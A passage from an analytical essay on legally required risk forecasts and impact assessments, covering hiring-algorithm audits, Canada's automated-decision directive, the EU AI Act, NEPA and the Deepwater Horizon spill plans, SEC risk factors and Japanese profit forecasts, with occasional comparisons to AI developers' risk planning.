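Gerchick and colleagues tried this comparison and mostly failed. Of the 25 reports they had from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024. Some of the new reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the old ones. Others gave no version number for the software, so a change in the ratio might reflect different applicants or a change the vendor had made to the tool. Some employers had also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, and the researchers could compare the two only because they had saved copies.

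Most of these problems would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would post them all on one public page. If the page also listed version numbers and dates, an employer could add a real forecast that anyone could check, such as an 80% chance that the ratio for women will stay above 0.8 next year.

### What the audits changed

The law has had some effect on employers. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the audits had made some clients think seriously about their software for the first time. One auditor described clients going through something like the stages of grief, at first hoping they had sent the wrong data.

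Wright and colleagues consider this the law's most likely benefit. An employer that has to pay for an audit must first find out what its tools do, and may decide that it doesn't need them. But dropping a tool doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer, because the employer goes back to human reviewers, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal agencies have less room to decide that the duty does not apply to them. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, whether or not the software is the main factor. Before launching such a system, an agency must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results on the government's open data site. Researchers can therefore find published assessments in one place,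 but an agency that never files will not appear there.

The questionnaire assigns points to answers. One question asks whether the effects of a decision would be reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, with more points for worse answers. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, is the raw impact score. A system that scores up to 25% is at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and above that at Level IV. Other questions cover precautions such as consultation, checks on data quality and audit trails. If an agency earns at least 80% of the points available for these, it may deduct 15% from the raw score.

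Suppose an agency wants software to suspend benefit payments, and its answers give a raw score of 54%. This puts the system at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the agency has also earned 80% for its precautions, the deduction takes the score below 50%, and the system drops to Level II, where the software may decide alone. Good precautions can justify lighter oversight, but a precaution such as an audit trail doesn't make it easier for a family to recover from two months without money.

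An agency just above a boundary therefore has a reason to choose the milder answer, much as the German banks had a reason to report lower default risks. An answer such as "likely reversible" would also be hard to prove wrong, because it has no number or date. The agency could instead forecast that it will overturn fewer than 3% of suspensions on appeal in the first year, and its own records would show whether the forecast was right.

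### Colorado and the EU postpone

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required businesses to write impact assessments if they used AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower law in its place, so no business ever had to write an assessment under the original.

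The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), businesses will have to notify people before an automated system helps make such a decision, and offer an explanation and an appeal if the decision goes against them. None of these duties requires businesses to predict anything. Enforcement was on hold in June because the state's attorney general had to write rules first and a federal magistrate judge had barred it until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

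The EU's equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe who is likely to be affected, what specific harms those people might suffer, and how the organisation will respond if the harms occur. They must then notify the regulator of the results. The duty was to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus delayed it until December 2027.

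Article 27 requires more foresight than New York's law does, because it covers harms that have not happened yet. But it does not require probabilities, so a hospital could comply by writing that some patients "may experience unequal treatment".

### Assessments that nobody publishes

European organisations have had a similar duty since 2018. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. It does not have to publish the result, and it must consult the regulator only if the risk would remain high without further measures.

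Anyone judging these assessments must therefore rely on those that organisations choose to release or that become public through court cases and freedom of information requests. The ones organisations choose to release may be unusually good. For example, if organisations wrote 1,000 assessments, 300 of them thorough, and published 10% of the thorough ones and 1% of the poor ones, a researcher would find 30 thorough assessments and 7 poor ones. About 81% of the published assessments would be thorough, compared with 30% of all assessments.

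Court cases may distort the picture the other way, because people sue when something has gone wrong. Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition after the cameras scanned his face. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London examined the assessment that the police had written for the technology under a UK law with a similar duty. The police had concluded that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy. The judges disagreed, and held that the assessment had failed to deal properly with the risks to the people scanned.

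## Environmental impact statements and oil spill plans

American courts have reviewed legally required forecasts for more than fifty years. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), a federal agency must predict how a major project will affect the environment before building, funding or permitting it. Agencies have since written tens of thousands of environmental impact statements about dams, highways, forests and oil leases, and many are old enough that their predictions can be checked against what happened.

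### A duty to look

*The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander 2011), a report for Congress, describes three levels of environmental review. An agency that expects significant effects writes a full environmental impact statement. If it isn't sure, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. It can use a "categorical exclusion", and write almost nothing, for routine activities it has already judged harmless as a class.

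Under the Act's current wording, a full statement must cover the project's "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" (Wedeking 2025, *The U.S. Supreme Court Tames the NEPA Beast*). It must also cover a reasonable range of alternatives and any harm the agency could not avoid if the project went ahead. The agency publishes a draft, invites public comments, and answers them in the final version.

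Opponents can then sue, and the court asks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. So a judge can send back a statement that ignored an endangered fish, but can't stop an agency that candidly described the harm to the fish and decided to build anyway.

The Act does not require the agency to compare its forecast with the result after construction, although agencies sometimes have to monitor the safeguards they promised. So an agency can lose in court for leaving something out, but not for making a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

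### Why the statements grew

Suppose a highway department thinks that a new road will cut a salamander population by 30%. If it writes "30%", opponents can find a biologist who says 60%, but if it writes that the road "may adversely affect" salamanders, they have nothing to contest. If the department is unsure whether to mention bats, adding three pages about them takes little work, while leaving them out could lead to a year in court.

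In *Toward a smarter NEPA*, a 2002 law review article, Karkkainen argues that the two usual complaints about the National Environmental Policy Act, that it is weak and that it is slow, both stem from its reliance on predictions made in advance. Such predictions are always inexact and open to challenge, so agencies protect themselves by writing longer statements instead of better ones. In 2023 Congress limited most statements to 150 pages, excluding appendices.

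For a few years from 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, also required any agency that lacked important information to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was. Environmental groups used the rule in court, and in 1983 they persuaded a federal appeals court that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay, on the Gulf of Mexico.

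The Council dropped the rule in 1986, after complaints that it invited endless speculation. The replacement still required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only where credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. That limit is reasonable, since anyone can always imagine a worse case, but it also let agencies decide that a disaster wasn't worth analysing.

### What the audits found

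In the 1980s the political scientist Paul Culhane, with Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, checked 239 predicted impacts from a representative cross-section of 29 US environmental impact statements against what had happened. They found relatively few inaccurate forecasts and even fewer unanticipated impacts.

Only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecasts were so vague that they could hardly be wrong. Counting these vague forecasts as successes gives an accuracy rate of nearly 60%, while excluding them from the total gives a little over 40%. The researchers also warned that imprecise forecasts and poor data limited what they could conclude.

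Ralf Buckley's national audit of Australian statements, published in 1991, avoided the vagueness problem by using only predictions that were important, testable and in numbers. Their average accuracy was 44%. (This measures how close the numbers came, not the share of predictions that came true.) Where the impact proved worse than predicted, average accuracy was 33%, compared with 53% where it was as predicted or milder. If a share $w$ of the impacts proved worse than predicted, then

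$$33w + 53(1-w) = 44$$

which gives $w = 0.45$. The Australian forecasters were therefore not optimistic most of the time, but when they did underestimate the harm, they missed by more.

A later British study got better results. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* used site visits, interviews and documents to try to check 865 predictions from 28 UK projects against what happened. The researchers could audit only 488 (56%). They judged 383 of these accurate or nearly accurate, about 79% of the predictions they could audit but only 44% of the total.

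It's hard to know how impressive 79% is without knowing how easy the predictions were. If 80 of 100 possible impacts turn out to be minor, a consultant who writes "no significant impact" every time will be right 80% of the time without showing any ability to tell minor impacts from significant ones.

Some predictions did well because they drew on existing knowledge. *A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component* (Read, 1994) compared the wildlife section of the environmental impact statement for Olympic Dam, an Australian mine, with the results of ten years of monitoring. The statement had recorded or predicted more than 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species later found there. It did worse on mammals, whose populations in the area are sparse and erratic. The literature review was essential, but the pilot survey of the site was of little value. Predicting which animals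 live at a site, however, is much easier than predicting how a mine will affect them.

### Why so few predictions can be tested

Even a precisely worded prediction about a river can be tested only if someone measured the river before construction and kept measuring it afterwards. Developers have little reason to pay for this once they have permission. *Who's assessing the assessments*, in Canadian Consulting Engineer, quotes the ecologist Joanne Treweek, who thinks the lack of monitoring makes ecological assessment "useless as a mechanism for environmental regulation".

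Projects also change after the statement comes out. If engineers move a road 500 metres, nobody can check the forecast for the old route, even if the forecast was useful because it prompted the move. Auditors can also only visit projects that went ahead, so if agencies tend to abandon the projects forecast to do the most harm, audits leave out the forecasts that mattered most.

Even basic records are scarce. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Better Data Collection Would Improve Analysis of NEPA Regulations* cites a 2014 Government Accountability Office report that found few sources of data on how agencies carry out the Act. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports that only "a handful" of studies have tried to verify predictions. Such checks are possible, and a rule requires US transit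 agencies to do follow-up studies of some of their forecasts.

### Four reviews of one well

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling an exploratory well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. The well, called Macondo, leaked for 87 days. BOEM, the federal bureau that now manages offshore drilling, reports in its *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A* that between 53,000 and 62,000 barrels of oil escaped each day, about 4.9 million in total.

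The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed and approved the drilling, had covered BP's well in four environmental reviews. In April 2007 it completed impact statements for the national five-year leasing plan and for a series of Gulf lease sales. That October it assessed the sale in which BP bought the block and found no new significant impacts. In April 2009 it approved BP's exploration plan under a categorical exclusion.

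In the statement for the five-year plan, MMS used past spills to estimate the size of a large one. Alexander reports that it chose 1,500 barrels for a platform spill and 4,600 for a pipeline spill. MMS expected four platform spills over the 40-year life of the leases and did not consider what would happen if one were larger. For some resources, such as marine mammals, it concluded that the harm would depend on the timing and size of the spill, a prediction nobody could prove wrong. For others, such as beaches, it reasoned that 1,500 barrels spilled in deep water would be unlikely to reach shore.

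At 62,000 barrels a day, Macondo passed 1,500 barrels in about 35 minutes.

The 1,500-barrel figure may have been a good estimate of the typical large spill, but typical spills do little of the damage. If 99 spills released 1,500 barrels each and one released 4.9 million, the forecast would be right 99 times out of 100, and the one exception would account for 97% of the oil. The Gulf had already had such an outlier in 1979, when Ixtoc I, a Mexican exploratory well, blew out and leaked roughly 3 million barrels.

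Each later review relied on the earlier ones, a practice called tiering. It saves agencies from repeating themselves, and the Council on Environmental Quality had long encouraged it. Legal Planet's *Heads in sand oil in water* (2010) criticizes MMS for using broad statements with only minimal, optimistic analysis of spills to justify doing none for the site. A federal appeals court had declined to examine the review of the five-year plan because the government had not yet made any irreversible commitment at that stage.

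MMS also had better information than it used. In a 2000 review of deepwater operations, it had discussed in some detail how difficult a deepwater blowout would be to deal with, but Legal Planet's *New NEPA procedures for offshore drilling* (2010) reports that this discussion did not inform the later statements. While MMS was approving the exploration plan without further analysis, it was separately reviewing a response plan in which BP acknowledged a possible spill of up to 162,000 barrels a day.

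| Document | Spill size |
|---|---|
| MMS statement on the five-year plan, 2007: platform | 1,500 barrels in total |
| MMS statement on the five-year plan, 2007: pipeline | 4,600 barrels in total |
| BP response plan that MMS was reviewing separately | Up to 162,000 barrels a day |
| BP regional response plan, 2009 | 250,000 barrels a day |
| What happened | 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day, 4.9 million in total |

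The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) criticizes MMS fairly mildly. The Council accepted that MMS had carried out extensive reviews and, with lawsuits pending, did not judge whether they were adequate. But it recommended that future reviews cover unlikely but catastrophic spills, and that MMS's successor reconsider the exclusions. It also wanted Congress to lift a rule that gave the agency only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, which left little time to study a well a mile under water.

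### Walruses in the Gulf

The Oil Pollution Act separately requires oil companies to plan for spills. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) covered all its operations in the Gulf and ran to 582 pages. Its table of sensitive wildlife includes walruses, sea lions, seals and sea otters, none of which live near the Gulf. The Associated Press's *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed* found that the plan gave wrong telephone numbers for several marine life specialists and listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, four years before BP last revised it.

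The table that mentions walruses in BP's plan is a generic checklist of things that oil can harm, and BP did not claim that everything on it lived in the Gulf. But the checklist is boilerplate that would suit Alaska equally well, and other companies had the same one. A Houston contractor, The Response Group, prepared both BP's plan and ExxonMobil's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), and the two open with the same sentence apart from the company's name. At a House hearing in June 2010, Representative Edward Markey pointed out that five companies had nearly identical plans, and that three of them besides BP mentioned walruses.

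Some of this was defensible, because the companies hired the same clean-up firms and would have called out the same boats. *NTL 2006-G21* (2006), a notice to operators from the regulator, MMS, also encouraged each company to submit one regional plan for all its facilities in the Gulf.

The recovery figures in BP's spill plan were a more serious failure than the walruses. BP's worst case for an exploratory well was 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the rate of the Macondo spill. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) credits BP for this estimate but finds its claims about what it could do in response too optimistic. BP listed skimming vessels and other equipment able to recover 491,721 barrels a day, almost twice the worst-case flow. Federal scientists later estimated that skimming removed about 3% of the oil from Macondo. That is roughly 150,000 barrels over the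 whole response, an amount the listed equipment should have recovered in about seven hours.

A regulator could have found a problem in BP's oil spill response plan before any spill. The plan listed temporary storage for 299,066 barrels, which skimmers working at the stated rate would have filled in under 15 hours. BP had also sized its response for "an initial spill of 250,000 bbls", or one day's flow, and Macondo released almost twenty times that amount. PEER, a group that represents public employees, complains in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* that the government approved the plan even though it had nothing on how to cope with a deepwater blowout.

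BP did include some probabilities, using a government model to estimate the chance that oil from its worst-case well would reach each stretch of coast within 30 days. The estimate was 21% for Plaquemines Parish in Louisiana and no more than 3% for any other place. It was 1% for Escambia County in Florida, which includes Pensacola's beaches. Oil from the Macondo well, which was in the same part of the Gulf, reached both Plaquemines and Escambia.

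An event with a 1% chance does sometimes happen, but the figures also answered the wrong question. They gave the chance for one spill that starts on one day. A well that leaks for 87 days starts a new spill every day, with new winds and currents. If each day's oil had an independent 1% chance of reaching Escambia County, the chance that some of it would arrive is

$$1 - 0.99^{87} \approx 58\%$$

Winds persist from one day to the next, so the days aren't independent and the true figure would be lower, though still far above 1%. BP's forecast was specific and included a deadline and a probability, but it would have badly misled anyone in Pensacola who relied on it.

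### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke had described plans like this a decade earlier in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which examined plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, surviving a nuclear war, and cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska. The Alaskan plan covered a spill of 200,000 barrels, although nobody had ever cleaned up close to that much oil in open water. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 250,000 barrels there, and the clean-up largely failed.

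Clarke called plans for large oil spills "fantasy documents". An organisation that wants to do something dangerous must first show others that it can control the danger, so it can't admit that nobody knows how. Its planners instead start from something they understand, such as a small harbour spill, and describe a catastrophe as a larger version of it. Lists of boats and recovery rates then make a deep uncertainty look like an ordinary engineering problem.

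In Clarke's account, the planners may well believe what they write, because they have never had the experience that would correct them. A hospital that plans for fires learns from drills and small fires which doors stick, but a company that plans for a blowout a mile down may wait decades for one to test its plan. Meanwhile, regulators approve the plan and the drilling goes ahead.

The idea is close to symbolic compliance, but employers who set up ineffective grievance procedures could have chosen to treat their workers fairly, whereas BP in 2009 could not have written a truthful plan to recover 250,000 barrels of oil a day, because no method for doing so existed. To be truthful, BP would have had to write that most of the oil would stay in the sea, and a regulator would then have had to decide whether to permit the well on those terms. AI developers who must plan for losing control of a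 model face a similar temptation to claim they can do more than they can.

Clarke's account can be taken too far, since even a poor plan may contain useful contracts and telephone numbers. BOEM reports that more than 6,050 vessels and about 47,800 people joined the Macondo response, some of them from the clean-up firms BP had listed. The remedy is to separate the parts of a plan that rest on experience from the parts that don't. The government moved slightly towards this after the spill, when BSEE, one of the agencies that replaced MMS, issued *NTL 2012-N06* (2012). The notice encourages companies to describe a specific strategy for each worst-case scenario and to take the scenario's location into account.

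### What the duty achieved anyway

Defenders of NEPA can accept nearly all of this because they don't think forecasts are the Act's main product. Most studies conclude that the Act has had a moderately positive influence on agencies' decisions. From 1970, an agency that built dams needed biologists and archaeologists as well as engineers to write the statements, and these specialists sat in the meetings where engineers chose the site. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor argued that the specialists gained influence because outsiders could sue if the agency ignored them.

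Environmental assessments, which are shorter than full impact statements, may have done more to reduce harm. An agency doesn't have to write a full statement if its project will have no significant effects, so it has a reason to change the project until that is true, for example by moving a road or narrowing a culvert. Agencies do this for a great many projects that never make the news.

The Act also lets the public contribute knowledge that the agency lacks. A fisherman may know where herring spawn, for example, and the agency has to respond if he says so in a comment. A White House study of the Act's first 25 years called public information and input "a critical innovation", but called the Act's use in strategic planning "an unfulfilled promise".

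This is a good defence of the duty, but the benefit is hard to measure. Nobody can observe the road that the agency would have built without the Act, and the scarcity of data makes even rough comparisons difficult. The benefit also depends on outsiders being able to comment before the decision, which is the most useful part of the process. Deepwater Horizon is partly a case of a project that escaped this part. Fishermen in Louisiana could not comment on BP's exploration plan, because a categorical exclusion involves no draft for them to read.

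### *Seven County* and the narrower duty

In 2025 the Supreme Court made the duty much easier to satisfy. The case concerned a proposed railway to connect an oil-rich basin in Utah to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board approved it after preparing a 3,600-page impact statement. A federal appeals court found even this inadequate, because the Board had not fully analysed the effects of extra drilling at one end of the line and extra refining at the other.

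The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 29 May 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the vote was 8–0, with three justices joining a separate opinion and Justice Neil Gorsuch taking no part. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that NEPA is "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in Orrick's *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction* (2025).

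Schwabe's *Pruning the NEPA Judicial Oak* explains that courts must now give substantial deference to an agency's view of which effects are reasonably foreseeable, and that an agency can leave out effects that lack a close causal connection to the project or fall outside its legal authority. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that if a court still finds a flaw, it need not cancel the approval while the agency does more work.

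The railway case shows that foreseeability in law can differ greatly from foreseeability in the ordinary sense. A line built to carry crude oil out of a basin will probably lead to more drilling there, as anyone could have predicted. The Court did not dispute this, but held that the Board did not have to study the consequences because the drilling and refining were separate projects that the Board does not regulate. This limit makes some sense, since without it every statement could expand to cover the whole economy. But if each agency studies only its own project, nobody may forecast the combined effect.

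Lawyers disagree about how big a change this is. Attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposes much federal regulation, write in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a challenge under the Act. In their view, lower courts had turned a procedural law into one that often killed projects. Glicksman (2025), in a piece with the same title, finds it odd that deference to agencies is "all of a sudden" a bedrock principle. A year earlier, the Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

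The decision could improve or worsen forecasts. If Karkkainen is right that fear of litigation produces padding, an agency less worried about lawsuits could write 100 clear pages instead of 3,600 defensive ones, and could risk giving numerical forecasts. But lawsuits were also the closest thing the system had to an audit. An agency that no longer expects a judge to read its statement closely may put less work into it, and the decision doesn't require anyone else to check the results.

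In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality announced that it was withdrawing its government-wide regulations, which included a requirement to consider low-probability catastrophes. The withdrawal took effect that April. Agencies now write their own procedures, and several, including the Interior Department, issued new ones that summer. BOEM started to analyse catastrophic spills in its Gulf impact statements after Macondo, and it can continue to do so. But an agency that went back to assuming a spill of 1,500 barrels would now face a more deferential court, and no government-wide rule would require it to consider a larger one.

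## Risk warnings and profit forecasts required of listed companies

Companies with shares listed in the United States have to tell investors every year what might go wrong. In Japan, the stock exchange expects listed companies to publish a numerical forecast of next year's profit. Economists have studied both duties across thousands of companies, so there is far more evidence on these forecasts than on forecasts by AI developers or online platforms.

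### A duty to warn

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, made risk factors a compulsory part of the annual report (Form 10-K). *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, by Campbell, Chen and colleagues, quotes the rule as covering "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". Companies must also update the section in their quarterly reports if the risks change materially, though smaller companies are exempt. The SEC told companies to leave out risks that could apply to any company. It did not ask them to say how likely each risk was or when it might materialise.

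Some companies published risk warnings before they were required to, because doing so gave them legal protection. When a share price collapses, investors often sue and point to the company's earlier forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives the company a defence, called a safe harbour, if it labelled the forecast as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary" language about the important factors that could make it wrong. The company also has a defence if the investors can't prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false. These defences apply to private lawsuits, not to cases the SEC brings.

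Suppose a bakery chain forecasts a record year, but flour prices double, its shares lose half their value, and shareholders sue. A judge may well dismiss the case before trial if the chain had warned about flour prices, but the chain may have to pay millions to settle if it had warned only about rents and wages.

A lawyer therefore has good reason to add a paragraph about flour. If the paragraph costs $2,000 to write and omitting it could cost $50 million, it's worth adding for any risk with more than a 1 in 25,000 chance of leading to that loss. Investors don't sue over a warning about something that never happened, so the lawyer has little reason to delete anything. As a result, lawyers include almost every risk, and readers can't tell the probable ones from the remote ones.

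The 2005 rule probably strengthened this protection. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the compulsory risk factor section may count as the cautionary language the 1995 Act requires. Investors could also benefit, because managers who feel safer from lawsuits may be more willing to publish a numerical forecast.

The SEC has since tried to make risk-factor sections easier to use. According to the American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?*, a company with more than 15 pages of risk factors must now add a two-page summary. But lawyers still have the same reason to keep the full section long, since adding a summary is much safer than cutting warnings.

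### What the compulsory warnings told investors

Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared companies' risk-factor disclosures before and after they became compulsory. Under the voluntary system, companies at higher risk of lawsuits listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year, and wrote more readably than other companies. The gap narrowed after 2005 because the other companies improved. A legal duty can therefore raise standards among companies that previously felt little pressure to disclose risks.

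In the same study, Nelson and Pritchard tested how well the warnings reflected each company's actual risk, both the part that follows the whole market and the part specific to the company. They found that the warnings of companies at high risk of lawsuits were significantly more informative than those of other companies when disclosure was voluntary, but not when it was compulsory. The other companies may have caught up, or the best warnings may have become less useful once companies surrounded them with standard text.

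Campbell and colleagues examined whether the compulsory text gave investors useful information. They counted risk-related keywords and sorted them into types such as financial, tax and legal risk. The section made up 11% of the words in an average annual report. Companies that faced more risk disclosed more risk factors, and companies wrote most about the type of risk they faced. The information was also reflected in measures of company risk and in the value of the shares. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the disclosures were useful and specific to each company, which supported the SEC's decision to require them.

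The Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute examined the risk factors disclosed by the five largest companies in each of ten industries, together worth about $8 trillion. Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape* reports that the institute found the disclosures typically vague, repetitive and "boilerplate".

Some companies write more specific risk warnings than others, even where most of the text is vague. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured this by using software to count the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and dividing the count by the total words in the section. They found that the stock market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and that analysts were better able to assess a company's fundamental risk when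 its warnings were specific.

However, their measure doesn't require a forecast. A company could write that a fire might damage its Dublin data centre, which it opened in March 2024 for $800 million. The sentence contains a place, a date and a sum of money, so it would score well. It's more useful than a warning that "our facilities may suffer damage". But the company hasn't said how likely a fire is or when to expect one, so nobody can show that it was wrong.

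Companies may also be able to exploit how investors respond to specific warnings. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports controlled experiments in which specific detail about a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, while specific detail about its consequences made them less willing. Detail about causes apparently made the risk seem more knowable. A company that wants investors therefore has a reason to describe the possible causes of an accident carefully and stay vague about the damage.

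### Longer reports with some information in them

In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that annual reports became longer, more repetitive, less specific and harder to read between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate and more text copied from the previous year. The researchers used a statistical method to identify 150 topics from words that tend to occur together. Three topics accounted for virtually all of the increase in length: fair value, internal controls and risk factors. New regulatory requirements explained most of the increase.

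The growth continued after 2013. According to BloombergQuint, a typical annual report grew from about 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017, and the number of redundant sentences at the median company also quadrupled. If both grew fourfold, the share of redundant text stayed roughly the same. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any one of Dyer and colleagues' findings because their study is so broad.

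These results look hard to reconcile with Campbell and colleagues' favourable verdict. But Campbell and colleagues mainly asked whether riskier companies disclose more than safer ones, whereas Dyer and colleagues asked how reports change over time. Both can be right, as in this invented example:

| Company and year | Specific risks | Generic risks | Total | Specific share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer company, 2006 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 67% |
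| Riskier company, 2006 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 80% |
| Safer company, 2013 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 25% |
| Riskier company, 2013 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |

The riskier company listed more risks in both 2006 and 2013, so investors could still learn something from the length of the section. But as both reports became longer and more generic, the difference in length came to matter less, with the riskier company's list 67% longer in 2006 and only 25% longer in 2013. Investors who read the specific risks could still tell the two companies apart, as Hope and colleagues would expect.

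The age of the data may explain some of the disagreement, because warnings that were informative in 2006 may have become boilerplate by 2013. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang note in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* that academics have rated the disclosures more highly than regulators have, and that most academic evidence predates the 2008 financial crisis.

Most of these studies measure whether investors learned something about risk, not whether the warnings came true. Studies of changes in the text come closer to testing foresight. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors had significantly lower returns around the filing date than those that did not, so the new warnings seem to have contained bad news.

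Investors seem to notice changes in the wording of annual reports late. According to BloombergQuint, economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago found that these changes had little immediate effect on the share price but strongly predicted its later movements. An annual report may contain one new sentence among thousands of old ones, whereas a quarterly update is usually short. A regulator who receives a long risk assessment every year could save a lot of time by reading only what the company has changed.

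### Japan asks for a number

Japanese listed companies publish a short financial summary, the *kessan tanshin*, with their annual results. It also contains forecasts of next year's sales, ordinary income and net income. Researchers call these forecasts "effectively mandated" because the stock exchange puts strong pressure on companies to publish them. In the United States, fewer than half of listed companies give numerical forecasts of sales and profit.

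A typical company with a financial year ending in March publishes a numerical profit forecast in May. If it later expects profits to differ from the forecast by 30% or more, exchange rules require it to publish a revision. The following May, anyone can check the forecast against the profit in its audited accounts, which the company can't easily dispute.

Managers who are required to forecast profits can still choose the figure. Kato, Skinner and Kunimura (2009), in *Management Forecasts in Japan*, found that the first forecast of the year was systematically too high. Managers lowered it during the year, and most companies met or beat their latest forecast.

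Suppose a company forecasts a profit of ¥10 billion in May, lowers this to ¥7 billion in November, and earns ¥7.2 billion. Its profit is about 3% above the November forecast but 28% below the May one. The company will prefer the November comparison, so anyone checking outcomes has to keep the original forecast as well as the updates. The same applies when an AI developer can move its estimated date for a dangerous capability whenever the old date gets close.

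A small group of companies seems to cause much of the optimism. Hah, Kim and Cho (2011), in *Optimistic bias in management forecasts by Japanese firms to avoid forecasting losses*, attribute 61.6% of the overall bias to 5.25% of companies, which avoided forecasting a loss. If the 61.6% is simply this group's share of the total, its average bias compared with that of the other companies was

$$\frac{61.6/5.25}{38.4/94.75}\approx 29$$

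or about 29 times as large. Most managers were therefore much closer to the truth than the overall figure suggests. The serious distortion occurred where an honest forecast would have crossed an important line, from a small profit to a loss. Hah and colleagues attribute this partly to how a company's main bank would view a forecast loss.

The layout of the summary may be another cause. It puts next year's forecast beside this year's result, so readers can immediately see when a company forecasts lower profits. A manager who expects profits to fall slightly may be tempted to forecast steady profits instead.

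Forecasts can also be too low. Researchers matched a survey of Japanese companies with the companies' forecasts and results, according to a research summary from the American Accounting Association. Top managers published more pessimistic forecasts where lower-level managers had more say in setting budgets. Someone who must meet a sales target has a reason to propose a low one, and that caution seems to reach the published forecast. This weakens the idea that forecasts improve when the people closest to the work contribute to them. An engineer may know best when a model will become dangerous, but may also be the person who has to finish the safeguards by that date.

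The direction of bias depends on the forecaster's incentives. German banks reported low default risks because high ones raised their capital requirements, while Japanese companies near a loss forecast high profits because their lenders disliked losses. Requiring numerical forecasts doesn't remove the incentive to bias them, but it makes the bias easier to detect.

They also make it possible to correct a forecast. Suppose a company's first forecasts have averaged 20% above its results for the past five years. If it now forecasts ¥12 billion, an investor can divide by 1.2 and expect about ¥10 billion. The correction may fail in an unusual year, but it will usually be better than accepting the company's number. An investor can't correct a warning that profits "could be adversely affected" in this way, even if the company has repeated it for five years.

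The Japanese forecasts don't include probabilities. A company that forecasts a profit of ¥10 billion may be almost certain of it, or may think anything from a small loss to ¥20 billion is possible. Because the forecast is an amount and not the probability of an event, researchers can't give it a Brier score. They can measure error and bias, but they can't tell whether managers knew how uncertain the forecasts were. They could test this if companies gave a range they expected to contain the result 80% of the time.

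Profit is also unusually easy to forecast and check. Companies report it every year, accountants have agreed how to measure it, and auditors examine the result. A company that forecast "serious incidents involving our models" would need to define them and have someone independent count them before anyone could check the forecast.

### Risks that had already happened

US courts may check whether a risk had already occurred when a company said it "could" happen, but they don't normally check whether a warning later came true.

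Google discovered in March 2018 that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. In April its parent company, Alphabet, said in a quarterly report that its risk factors, which warned that such problems could occur, had not materially changed. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported the flaw in October, Alphabet's share price fell and investors sued.

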